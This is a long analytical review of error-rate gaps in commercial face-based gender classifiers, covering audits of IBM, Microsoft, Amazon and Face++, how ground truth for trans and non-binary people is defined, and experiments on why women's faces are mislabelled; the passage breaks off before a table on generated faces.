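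Face recognition has the same difficulty. *Face Recognition* (2020) reports that when software compares two images of the same person, the scores differ between subgroups in both level and spread, and that a single threshold gives the subgroups different false positive rates. It proposes choosing a threshold for each subgroup that produces the same rate. Buolamwini and Gebru could not vary the thresholds of the gender classifiers they tested, so *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) overstates their result when it credits them with demonstrating the effect of a single threshold. They showed that error rates differed between subgroups. For IBM's classifier alone, they also showed that confidence differed, since it was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

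The Face++ results look like what a shift in scores would produce. The classifier mislabelled 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women and 0.7 per cent of darker-skinned men. If darker faces were simply harder to classify, it should have made more errors on the men as well. More likely, darker-skinned people of both genders scored closer to the male end of the scale, which raises the error rate only for women.

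### Answers that testers leave out

An error rate can also fall because the classifier returns no answer for some images, or because the tester excludes low-confidence answers. IBM excluded such answers when it tested its new software on images modelled on the parliamentary benchmark, and in early 2018 it announced an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. IBM called this a "nearly tenfold increase in accuracy", Quartz reported. When Raji and Buolamwini tested IBM's product in August 2018, they found an error rate of 16.97 per cent for the same group.

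They had counted every label, taking whichever gender got the higher confidence, while IBM had counted only labels with confidence above 99 per cent. On NIST's scale from 0 to 1, IBM's rule labels a face "male" below 0.01 and "female" above 0.99, and gives no answer in between. The tenfold improvement therefore compares all of the old classifier's answers with only the new one's most confident answers. With all answers counted for both, the error rate fell by about half, from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent.

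An error rate of 16.97 per cent means 46 wrong labels and 225 right ones among the benchmark's 271 darker-skinned women. To reach IBM's figure of 3.46 per cent, the rule would have to remove at least 38 of the wrong labels, leaving 8 errors among 233 women. So if IBM's images and software were similar to those in the re-test, the rule excluded at least 14 per cent of the darker-skinned women from the calculation. The true share was probably higher, since a rule like this also removes some correct labels. The 2017 confidence scores suggest that it removed few lighter-skinned people.

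IBM's figure is still of some use, because a customer who acts only on labels with more than 99 per cent confidence can expect roughly that error rate. But the customer also needs to know how often the software will give no usable answer, and for whom.

NIST's figures have a similar weakness because they leave out images that a program failed to label. This hardly matters for eight of the nine programs, which failed to label fewer than 1 per cent of the images. MITRE's program failed to label 15.5 per cent. It labelled 90.8 per cent of the rest correctly, which put it in seventh place, but it correctly labelled about 77 per cent of all images, the worst result of the nine.

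The effect of failed images on the gap depends on how many were of women and how many were of men, and Ngan and Grother do not split the failures by gender. Among the images it labelled, MITRE's program was correct for 88.6 per cent of women and 93.0 per cent of men, a gap of 4.4 points. If 60 per cent of the failures were images of women, the program correctly labelled 72.0 per cent of all women and 81.5 per cent of all men, and the gap more than doubles to 9.5 points. If 60 per cent of the failures were images of men, the program's accuracy was 1.7 points higher for women than for men.

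An even more extreme case comes from a side test on 856 drawings of faces. NEC's best program was correct for 84.1 per cent of the drawings it labelled, but it had refused seven out of eight. (The developers had not designed their programs for drawings.)

Raji and Buolamwini also left out faces for which a product returned no prediction. They reported that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women in August 2018 was 1.52 per cent. Four errors among all 271 women would be 1.48 per cent, and five would be 1.85. Four errors among 263 or 264 women would be 1.52 per cent, so Microsoft's software probably gave no label to the other seven or eight. In that case, 11 or 12 of the 271 women did not get a correct label, or about 4 per cent, nearly three times the published error rate.

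Leaving out faces that the software fails to detect doesn't always make the gap look smaller than it is. Buolamwini has described how face analysis software failed to detect her own face until she put on a white mask, and if software often fails on darker-skinned women, leaving out those failures makes it look more accurate than it is. But *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), which tested detection on deliberately degraded photographs, found slightly more errors on masculine-looking people than on feminine-looking people in all but one of its photo collections. On the Adience photographs, the error measure was 19.8 per cent for masculine-looking people and 18.8 per cent for feminine-looking people. A difference that small would barely affect the gap between women and men, though it could hide a larger difference between subgroups.

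### Amazon's objections

Amazon's classifier did worst in the August 2018 re-test, mislabelling 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women. In January 2019, the day after the results came out, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that face analysis doesn't show how accurate face recognition is, which is a separate dispute, and made three objections to the error rates.

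Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had not stated what confidence threshold they used. He wrote that the results look very different at the recommended level. However, the 99 per cent that AWS recommends is for police who use face recognition to identify people. Wood gave no recommended level for gender labels and no gender error rates at any level. In his own example of face analysis, a search for photographs of people in sunglasses, he explained that customers often accept a lower confidence to get more results. The recommendation for police was also fairly new. According to POGO, a US watchdog group, an Amazon spokesperson had recommended at least 95 per cent in response to an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union, and a company blog post gave 99 per cent the same day.

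Buolamwini answered in a post, which Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarizes. She pointed out that software can report high confidence in a wrong answer, and that people who use face analysis often keep the default settings. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition supported her second point when its spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it used the results only as leads. This example also involves face recognition rather than gender classification, but customers seem unlikely to be more careful with gender labels.

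Wood is right that the confidence threshold matters, as IBM's self-test shows. His objection would have been stronger if he had published each subgroup's error rate above the recommended threshold and the share of people whose results fall below it.

Wood also objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version, saying Amazon had made significant improvements in November. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using older versions, and asked how many had adopted the new one. Wood wrote only that Amazon makes improvements available in all regions as soon as it has validated them. The August result fairly measured what Amazon was selling in August. Later versions may well have been much better. Amazon's software made almost no gender errors on the celebrity photographs that Raji and colleagues used in 2019, though those were different faces. The update may also explain why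 Amazon could not reproduce the study's results, as Wood reported.

Finally, Wood cited Amazon's own test of the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of six groups: South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. Amazon found "no significant difference" in accuracy between the ethnicities. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had revealed too little about the images for anybody to judge the result. Wood did not give the subjects' ages or skin types, the source of the photographs or the error rates.

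The test was large enough to detect a gap like the one from August. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and error rates around 5 per cent, chance rarely produces a difference of more than about 2 points. But Wood's finding concerns differences between ethnicities, and Wood reported no comparison between women and men. A classifier that mislabels 6 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men in every ethnic group would therefore pass the test.

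About 45 researchers, some of them from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Intel and Microsoft, sided with Buolamwini in an open letter. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that they accused Amazon of having "misrepresented the technical details for the work" and called on it to stop selling Rekognition to the police. One of the researchers, Anima Anandkumar, had been a principal scientist at AWS.

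### What 271 women can establish

The most quoted number in this debate is the 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women whom IBM's classifier mislabelled in 2017. It stands for 94 women out of 271. With a different 271 women from the same population, the result would have been somewhat different, and the standard formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval estimates by how much. With p for the error rate and n for the number of people:

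p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.347 ± 1.96 × √(0.347 × 0.653 / 271) = 0.347 ± 0.057

The interval runs from 29 to 40 per cent. Although it is wide, chance cannot explain the gap with lighter-skinned men, whose error rate was 0.3 per cent. But chance can easily explain the difference between IBM's 34.7 per cent and Face++'s 34.5 per cent, so that difference is not a sound basis for ranking the two products.

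Smaller groups give wider confidence intervals. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, reports a highest error rate of 47 per cent, for women with the darkest skin. They are only some of the 271 darker-skinned women, and if there were 100 of them, the interval would extend about 10 points in each direction. A classifier with a true error rate of 10 per cent would still classify all 27 of the lighter-skinned South African women correctly about one time in 17.

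The benchmark exposed the gaps of 2017, but its small samples made it hard to compare the best products a year later, because they made so few errors. Microsoft's 2018 error rate of 1.52 per cent for darker-skinned women represents about four women. The formula above is unreliable for so few errors, but an exact calculation gives an interval from about 0.4 to 3.8 per cent. One more mislabelled woman would have raised the rate to almost 1.9 per cent. Face++ mislabelled about 11 women, or 4.1 per cent. The difference is about 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.8, so the benchmark cannot reliably show which product was better for darker-skinned women.

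These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume a random sample, but members of parliament are not a random sample of any wider population. A larger sample does little to correct this. NIST's test used 472,762 images of women, so the interval around the error rate of NEC's best classifier extends less than a tenth of a percentage point in each direction. Yet the results for older women show that a different mix of ages would have changed that rate far more than random sampling error could.

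### Difference or ratio

Between 2017 and 2018, the difference between Microsoft's error rates for women and men fell to less than a tenth of its former size, but the ratio between them grew by about half. The table gives error rates in per cent, with two classifiers tested by NIST for comparison.

| Classifier | Women | Men | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
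| Microsoft, 2018 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| NEC E32D | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Tsinghua F30D | 12.3 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Microsoft's error rate fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level for women and about a seventeenth for men. The difference between the two rates shrank because both fell a long way, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's grew because the men's rate fell by a larger factor.

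The ratio also becomes unstable when errors are rare. Microsoft's 2018 error rates correspond to about five mislabelled women and one mislabelled man. With one more mislabelled man, the ratio would have been about 3 instead of 6, and with none it would have been undefined. Either change would have moved the difference between the error rates by less than 0.2 percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether it compares error rates or accuracy. Microsoft's accuracy for men was 1.09 times its accuracy for women in 2017 and 1.01 times in 2018, so by that ratio the gap nearly closed.

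For comparing products, the difference between the two error rates seems better than their ratio, as long as both rates appear next to it. Without them, readers couldn't see that NEC's classifier and Tsinghua's differ enormously in how many people they mislabel, despite having almost the same gap. Companies have tended to use ratios to describe their own progress. IBM reported a "nearly tenfold" improvement, and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat, announced that it had cut errors by up to 20 times on darker-skinned people and by 9 times on women.

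Buolamwini told the House committee that even gaps of a few percentage points affect many people when companies apply the software to millions or hundreds of millions of faces. At the error rates from the re-test, Microsoft's 2018 classifier would mislabel 900,000 out of 100 million women and 150,000 out of 100 million men.

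## Who decides whether a label is wrong

All of these error rates depend on the ground truth, the answers that the testers treated as correct. If the testers had used different answers, a label counted as an error could have been counted as correct, with no change to the software.

### Where the answers come from

NIST took the labels it treated as correct from the government files, which recorded a sex for each visa applicant and each person in a mugshot. Buolamwini and Gebru had no such files, so they judged each parliamentarian's gender from the name, the title (such as "Ms" or "Mr") and the appearance in the portrait. Neither team asked the people in the photographs their gender.

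Other researchers have judged gender by looking at the faces. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, quotes one team that labelled an existing collection of faces by hand, and another that found a face tagged female and wrote, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" The second team could not check its suspicion, and Keyes points out that the team did not consider that the person might be transgender.

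Keyes also describes a 2016 check that relied on people's own words. The researchers counted Twitter users as women if their profiles contained words such as "girl", "wife" or "mom", and as men if they contained words such as "guy", "husband" or "dad". Commercial software labelled 82 per cent of the 2,433 women as female and 86 per cent of the 2,033 men as male. Some profile pictures probably showed somebody else, so some of the mismatches may not have been software errors.

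### Recorded sex, gender identity and perceived gender

These methods measure three different things. Recorded sex is the entry in an official document, usually the sex assigned at birth, although some countries let people change the entry. Gender identity is the gender a person knows themselves to have. Perceived gender is the gender other people take someone to be.

For most people, sex assigned at birth, gender identity and perceived gender all agree. They can differ for transgender (trans) people, whose gender identity differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Trans people include trans women, trans men and many non-binary people, whose gender is neither simply "woman" nor simply "man". Perceived gender can also differ from the other two for anyone who dresses or wears their hair in an unexpected way.

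Suppose a classifier labels a trans woman "female", but her passport still says "male". Strangers see her as a woman. The label is an error in a test that uses passports as the ground truth, but correct in one that uses gender identity or strangers' perceptions.

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) describes a real photograph of this kind, which showed a man in drag. IBM's classifier labelled him female and Microsoft's labelled him male. Microsoft's label matches his identity, but IBM's may well match what a passer-by would have thought.

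Vendors rarely make clear which of the three their labels refer to. Scheuerman and colleagues examined ten commercial services, and most of those with a gender classifier returned "male" or "female" under the heading "gender", though these words usually refer to sex. The exception was Clarifai, which called its classifier "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", which comes closest to describing perceived gender.

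### 2,450 photographs from Instagram

Keyes called for a test of gender classifiers on photographs of trans people. Scheuerman and colleagues published one a year later, using people's descriptions of themselves as the ground truth.

They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances for words that describe gender and received 24. From these they chose seven that were common as Instagram hashtags and had a fairly clear meaning: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender (having no gender). For each hashtag they collected 350 photographs from recent posts rather than Instagram's "Top" feed, which favours celebrities and influencers. Every photograph had to show only one face, with at least three quarters of it visible and no heavy filters.

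They ran the photographs through classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. The study also included Google's service, which had no gender classifier, only descriptive labels such as "lady". They left out Face++ because its owner reserved the right to use submitted photographs for its own research. They counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" as correct for #man and #transman. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

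| Hashtag | IBM | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 |
| #man | 97.4 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 94.3 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 77.4 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 71.4 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 76.0 | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system with two labels has no correct answer for a non-binary person, so Scheuerman and colleagues set the accuracy for photographs under three hashtags at zero without measuring it. Those hashtags make up 1,050 of the 2,450 photographs. The software's average accuracy is about 88 per cent without them and 51 per cent with them.

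Among the groups they could have labelled correctly, all four products did worst on trans men. Microsoft was the most accurate on trans men according to the paper's text, but according to its table Clarifai was, at 76.0 per cent. With 350 photographs per hashtag, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance, but Amazon's 61.7 per cent is too far below the others for chance to explain it.

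Error rates were higher for men than for women, the reverse of the earlier tests. They averaged 2.4 per cent for #man and 1.7 per cent for #woman, and the difference between trans men (29.5 per cent) and trans women (12.7 per cent) was much larger. Age may partly explain the reversal, since people who post selfies under hashtags are probably younger than parliamentarians, and NIST's classifiers did worst on older women. Scheuerman and colleagues did not record age or skin colour.

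The hashtags are also an imperfect record of identity. Many people used several, and a trans man may well tag a photograph #man, so the first two rows don't contain only cisgender people (those who are not trans). People who announce their gender publicly on Instagram are not a random sample of trans people. The researchers also picked clear photographs, which probably made the classifiers more accurate than they would be in a shop or a station.

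### What the classifiers were tracking

Scored by gender identity, the four products were right for 87 per cent of the trans women and 70 per cent of the trans men. Scored by sex assigned at birth, which would make "male" the correct label for a trans woman, they would have been right for only 13 and 30 per cent. *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, an article on the US student news site The College Fix, was therefore wrong to conclude from these results that the software detects a person's sex.

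The classifiers didn't detect gender identity either. If they had, their results for trans people would have been as good as those for everyone else. The most plausible reading is that they relied on appearance, and that many trans people look enough like the gender they identify with for the software to label them that way. Nobody asked strangers to label the same photographs, so this test doesn't measure how well the classifiers matched perceived gender.

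Classifiers that judge gender by appearance also mislabel people who aren't trans. Clarifai's was the only classifier to mislabel a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket, with a confidence of 0.951. In *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2019), Scheuerman said such systems could reinforce stereotypes of how women and men should look, "and that impacts everyone".

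### A 2026 audit of the documentation

Researchers could test new versions of the products on the parliamentary portraits, but not on the Instagram photographs, which Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed to protect the people in them. Quaresmini and Zanotti say that other collections with non-binary faces have also been kept private to protect people's privacy, because researchers have typically taken the pictures from social networks without consent.

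*Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) audited Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI by comparing the companies' public documentation, and some news reports, with a list of 19 recommended practices. The audit used no photographs. The practices include questioning whether a product needs to identify gender at all, not inferring gender from external features alone, and allowing for non-binary people.

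Amazon and Face++ met none of these three recommendations and still sorted faces into two genders. Google met the first and third, having removed gender labels from its product in 2020.

The audit is qualitative and gives no error rates, so it can't show whether 2026 products mislabel fewer trans men than 2019 products did. It also measures what companies publish more than what they do, because Ferreira and Valença recorded "does not follow" whenever they found no public statement about a practice, even though the company might follow it internally. Google's inclusion is odd, because the audit's criteria excluded products without gender recognition.

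Their most useful finding here is that Amazon's database for recognizing celebrities includes non-binary people, even though AWS says in its documentation that Rekognition predicts gender from physical appearance and is not meant to categorize gender identity. The company apparently uses identity for people it can look up and appearance for everyone else. Checking Rekognition's labels against people's identities therefore tests for something Amazon says the system does not predict, although a customer who receives the label "Female" may not know that.

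### The objection to the task itself

Better training data might raise accuracy for trans men to 98 per cent. Keyes argues that this would not make gender classification acceptable.

Keyes read 58 research papers on gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017, and found that 95 per cent treated gender as having two categories, 72 per cent treated it as unchangeable and 60 per cent treated it as a matter of physical features. A further 12 papers used such software to study people's behaviour, mostly on social networks, and none of the 12 discussed these assumptions or mentioned trans people.

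Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one group are discrimination, however small the group, and that trans people already meet the same mistake in most other parts of life. This answers a possible defence of the classifiers, that every algorithm makes errors and trans people are a small part of the population. *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) cites an estimate of 1.4 million trans people in the United States, roughly 0.6 per cent of adults. If a classifier had an error rate of 21 per cent for them, about the average for the two trans hashtags, and 2 per cent for everybody else, its overall error rate would be only about 2.1 per cent.

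More training photographs of trans people could reduce those errors. Keyes accepts that developers have built systems this way, but objects that such systems still need a fixed list of categories, which could never cover all non-binary genders. Keyes's deeper objection is that the software assigns a gender from outside, whereas being trans means that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes precedence over the gender others assigned them. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms", and advises designers not to build or use gender classifiers.

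Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology, about software that classifies gender. The researchers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots, and asked the interviewees how they would feel about being labeled correctly or incorrectly. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for the people being classified. Five disputed that software could read gender from external features at all. One of the technologists said, "The very premise is flawed," and added that more categories would not help.

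The interviewees were reacting to imagined situations, and 13 people are too few to show how common these views are. One interviewee thought that well-designed technology could be "empowering". Scheuerman and colleagues likewise suggest that a correct label might please some trans women and men. Hamidi and colleagues write that they are not necessarily calling for eliminating gender recognition, and recommend telling people about it and letting them opt out.

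The disagreement depends on whether the label is a statement about who someone is or about how they look. Keyes's argument is strong against labels that state who someone is, and equal error rates do not answer it. A classifier that mislabelled 2 per cent of women, men, trans women and trans men would still be wrong about every non-binary person and would still overrule the other people it mislabelled. "This face looks feminine to most people" does not contradict what anyone knows about themselves. But a vendor cannot resolve the disagreement by renaming the output, because a customer who uses it to decide who may enter a women's changing room is treating it as a statement about who someone is.

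### When appearance is what matters

Some discrimination depends on how people look. An employer who turns away applicants who look like women acts on perceived gender, regardless of the applicants' legal gender or how they identify. To study that employer's decisions, a researcher needs to know how the applicants appeared, so the right ground truth is strangers' judgements of their gender rather than the applicants' own.

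Researchers also study pictures of people they cannot ask about their gender. In its text in beSpacific's *How does a computer 'see' gender?*, the Pew Research Center, a US research organization, says it used a classifier to measure how often women and men appear in online image search results. Keyes's alternative of using the gender people disclose themselves would not work for thousands of unidentified faces.

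Unequal error rates can distort such a count. If p is the true share of women in the pictures, then

Share labelled female = p × (1 − false male rate) + (1 − p) × false female rate

Suppose half of the people are women and the classifier mislabels 20 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men. It labels 42.5 per cent of the faces female, so women appear to be under-represented when they aren't. A researcher who knows the two error rates can correct the total:

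p = (0.425 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.50

Researchers can apply the correction without knowing which faces the classifier got wrong, but they need error rates measured on similar pictures and against the same ground truth, which here is perceived gender. Using rates from passport data could give the wrong answer.

Scheuerman and colleagues accept that work against gender bias sometimes needs gender labels. Their example is software meant to bring more women into a company. The software should count trans women as women, but trans people are also under-represented in hiring, and measuring that would require labels that reveal who is trans. An employer could then use those labels to reject trans applicants.

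Researchers can sometimes get gender labels without using a gender classifier. We Count, a set of projects on inclusive AI, summarizes a study of photographs of members of the US Congress, in which image-labelling software attached three times as many labels about physical appearance to women as to men. Politicians' genders are publicly known, so the study didn't need software to guess them. It also found a kind of bias that no error rate would reveal. Labels could be "correct and biased at the same time", because the software reported only some of the many true things it could have.

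### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti start from the fact that companies already use gender classifiers, and take no position on whether the classifiers should exist. Their other starting point is that people can correct a stranger who addresses them as the wrong gender, but usually have no way to correct a classifier.

One proposed system analyses a photograph of the user's face and displays a label. The user then has five seconds to replace the label by typing "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If the user types nothing, the label stands. The system exists as a preliminary prototype, with no reported tests with users.

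How much this would help depends on how many people react in time. If e is the share of a group that the classifier mislabels and c is the share of those people who correct it, the remaining error rate is

e × (1 − c)

If half of the mislabelled people corrected the software, the average error rate for trans men in the Instagram test would fall from 29.5 to about 15 per cent. For non-binary people, who are all mislabelled at first because the classifier starts with only two labels, it would fall from 100 to 50 per cent. About 94 per cent of the mislabelled trans men would have to correct the software within five seconds to bring their error rate down to the 1.7 per cent that women had without any corrections.

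Treating silence as agreement would also make the company undercount its errors. If only half of the mislabelled people react, a company that counts corrections will find only half of its errors. The published procedure also accepts only the three listed answers and otherwise keeps the original label, so someone who types "agender" after the software has labelled them a woman keeps that label. Quaresmini and Zanotti say developers could easily add more labels, but every list will leave somebody out.

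They discuss the possibility that people might lie, such as a man who "corrects" his label to get a benefit reserved for women. They propose forbidding gender classifiers wherever the label decides whether someone gets a service or an advantage. This would rule out using them to check who may join a women-only app. It would also rule out the Berlin ticket machines that used gender recognition to give women a discount on International Women's Day in 2019, which VentureBeat reported in *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. Such a machine overcharges any woman it labels male unless she can correct the label, but allowing corrections lets anybody claim the discount, which makes the camera pointless.

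The restriction leaves the proposal with few applications, and none of NIST's four suggested uses fits it well. People walking past an advertising screen or into a shop are unlikely to stop and type, controlling access to reserved areas is a forbidden use, and a person the police are looking for in a database is not there to answer. Quaresmini and Zanotti say the procedure is realistic mainly in smartphone apps, such as an online clothes shop that sends customers straight to the women's or men's section.

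In such an app, the company could simply ask users their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti raise this objection and concede that corrections make the system slower and less automatic, but they consider this acceptable because it gives people the final say. They also hope to use the corrections, with consent, to train better classifiers, though a company could collect the same data by asking for a photograph and a gender. The main practical advantage of using a classifier is that most users would not have to type anything. Those it misclassifies would have to look at the wrong label and then correct it, a burden that Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge may itself be unjust. One of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed had already suggested in 2018 that technology should "just ask" which pronouns a person uses.

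## Why women's faces are misclassified more often, and how large the gap is now

Most tests that take recorded sex or perceived gender as the ground truth have found more errors on women's faces than on men's. To find the causes, some researchers train the same classifier on different photographs and compare the error rates, while others change one feature of a face, such as skin colour, and check whether the label changes. The experiments suggest that classifiers learn to recognise only a narrow range of women's appearances, because the women in the training photographs tend to be younger than the men and to have long hair and make-up.

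### Which women the training photographs show

A large gap can appear even when about half the faces in the training photographs are women's, so a shortage of women, the simplest explanation, can't be the only one. *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) started with a ready-made classifier trained on about 47,000 faces, 49.5 per cent of them female. When tested on 2,504 photographs of mostly East Asian people, half of them women, the classifier was correct for 97.9 per cent of the men and 48.6 per cent of the women.

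More training on other photographs nearly closed that gap. After training on FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 photographs spread fairly evenly over seven racial groups, the classifier was correct for 95.4 per cent of men and 79.7 per cent of women. After another round, on a mixture that included pictures from the same collection as the test, it was correct for 96.2 per cent of both. The classifier's design stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the photographs. Some of the final gain may have come from training on that collection's style of picture.

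The measured gap between women and men depends heavily on which women the test includes. Krishnan trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. On other CelebA photographs, it classified 99.2 per cent of women and 97.3 per cent of men correctly. On FairFace photographs, it was correct for 89.5 per cent of Black men but only 64.2 per cent of Black women.

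### Skin colour and exposure

A classifier may fail on women who differ from those it was trained on, and after the 2017 audit, skin colour seemed the difference most likely to matter. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), mostly at IBM Research, tested the effect of skin colour on its own in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They used the August 2018 version of IBM's classifier and a replica of the parliamentary benchmark with 1,204 portraits. The classifier was correct for 82.5 per cent of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5 per cent of every other subgroup.

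In these portraits, darker and lighter skin differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue. The researchers therefore used two methods to change the brightness of a face without changing its shape. One added or subtracted a fixed amount. The other, which looked more realistic, adjusted the face's brightness values to match those of lighter or darker skin. The researchers then ran the altered portraits through the classifier.

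Lightening or darkening the skin changed few labels. Of the 212 darker-skinned women, the first lightening method corrected the labels of 5 and the second corrected 9. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

"Minimal" slightly understates the effect of lightening the skin, though most of the errors remained. The classifier had mislabelled only about 35 of the darker-skinned women, so lightening corrected between a seventh and a quarter of the errors. It may also have caused some new ones, which would make the net effect smaller. With the more realistic method, the average score also moved slightly towards "female", by more than chance would explain.

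Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, reached a similar result with artificial faces. Paid raters first judged 5,000 generated faces for gender, skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes. The researchers used these ratings to make the image generator change one attribute while holding the others nearly constant. They produced 1,000 sets of eight matching faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and female or male appearance. Five people rated each attribute of each new face, and their judgement of its gender served as the ground truth. Removing children and unconvincing or ambiguous images left 5,335 faces.

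Two classifiers built for the study made the same pattern of errors on parliamentary portraits as the commercial products of 2017. On the matched faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, facial hair, make-up, hair length and age each had a significant effect.

The generator did not hold everything constant. It tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman, which could have helped the classifiers and hidden an effect of skin colour. It was also trained on mostly white faces, so its darker-skinned women may have had features more typical of white women. Both experiments came partly from companies whose products had done badly in the audits, and several of the researchers on the second worked at Amazon Web Services. However, the experiments used different methods and their results agree.

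The two results suggest that the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women comes mainly from features that correlate with skin colour, a possibility Buolamwini and Gebru had raised. Neither result makes the gap smaller.

No one has properly tested whether camera exposure contributes to these errors. The closest test is the first of the two lightening methods, which adds a fixed amount of brightness. This resembles a longer exposure, and it corrected only five errors. But a badly underexposed photograph loses detail in dark areas, and brightening it later cannot restore that detail. The official portraits were mostly well lit, so the experiment is weak evidence about dim pictures from a camera in a shop.

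### Hair length

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. They sorted all the women in their portraits by hair length and got these percentages of correct labels from IBM's classifier:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75 | 90 |
| Long hair | 92 | 99.5 |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of the lighter-skinned women), but this can explain only part of the gap. If long hair had been equally common in both groups, at the lighter-skinned women's rate, and the percentages in the table had stayed the same, the classifier would have been correct for about 84 per cent of the darker-skinned women instead of 80, and the gap would have shrunk from about 15 points to 11.

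The researchers then cropped the portraits to the face to remove hair altogether. They used other classifiers for this test because IBM's service did not let them control the crop. One classifier was correct for 66.3 per cent of darker-skinned women and 80.6 per cent of lighter-skinned women, and another for about 82 and 98 per cent. Because the gap persisted, they concluded that hair was not the cause either.

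That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The cropped portraits show that a gap can arise when hair isn't visible, but not that hair has no effect when it is. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' matched faces, women with shorter hair were mislabelled more often, whether their skin was light or dark. Hair length made no difference for men, possibly because the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. Hair therefore looks like one cause, though not the only one. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also identifies hairstyle as a main cause of errors on women, in both gender classification and face matching.

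### Make-up and the shape of the face

To find out what a classifier uses when hair isn't visible, Muthukumar and colleagues searched each portrait for a small set of features that was enough on its own to produce the same label. For women, these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips often pink or red. For men, they were the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the classifier, which they trained on CelebA, learned to treat celebrities' make-up as a sign of being female.

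This shows what the classifier relies on when it labels a face correctly. None of these studies photographed the same women with and without make-up, so we don't know how many women it would label correctly if they put on lipstick. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that make-up affected the error rate after they adjusted for the other attributes they measured.

The evidence that face shape explains the errors is weaker still. Muthukumar and colleagues cite measurements showing that the cheekbones and lips of women of African and European descent differ on average, and infer that a classifier trained mainly on European faces will do worse on African ones. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, 2020) found high error rates for Black women and attributed them to Black women's and Black men's faces being similar in shape. Both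 explanations are plausible, but neither study varied face shape while keeping everything else the same.

### Age and expression

Age clearly affects error rates, though not always to women's disadvantage. NIST found in 2015 that classifiers were much less accurate on older women and often labelled young boys female. One of Balakrishnan and colleagues' classifiers also tended to label baby boys female.

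In a newer example, *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* reports that a classifier trained on FairFace was correct for 83.8 per cent of women and 68.9 per cent of men in their twenties. Among people in their sixties, it was correct for 57.9 per cent of women and 88.4 per cent of men. The older people were, the more likely the classifier was to label them male, which raised its accuracy for men and lowered it for women.

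The effect of expression is harder to judge. Balakrishnan and colleagues analyzed smiling and frowning but did not list expression among the significant attributes. In the newest tests, error rates were very high for women described as unhappy, but those women differed from the happy ones in much more than expression.

### Happy and unhappy women who do not exist

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with the image generator Stable Diffusion, versions 2.1 and 3.5. Their prompts asked for a front photo of a woman or man of a given race (Asian, Black or white), usually with an adjective such as "happy", "unhappy" or "attractive". They cropped each picture to the face and ran it through three widely used classifiers: InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, which is named after the collection. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.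 "Neutral" means the prompt had no adjective.

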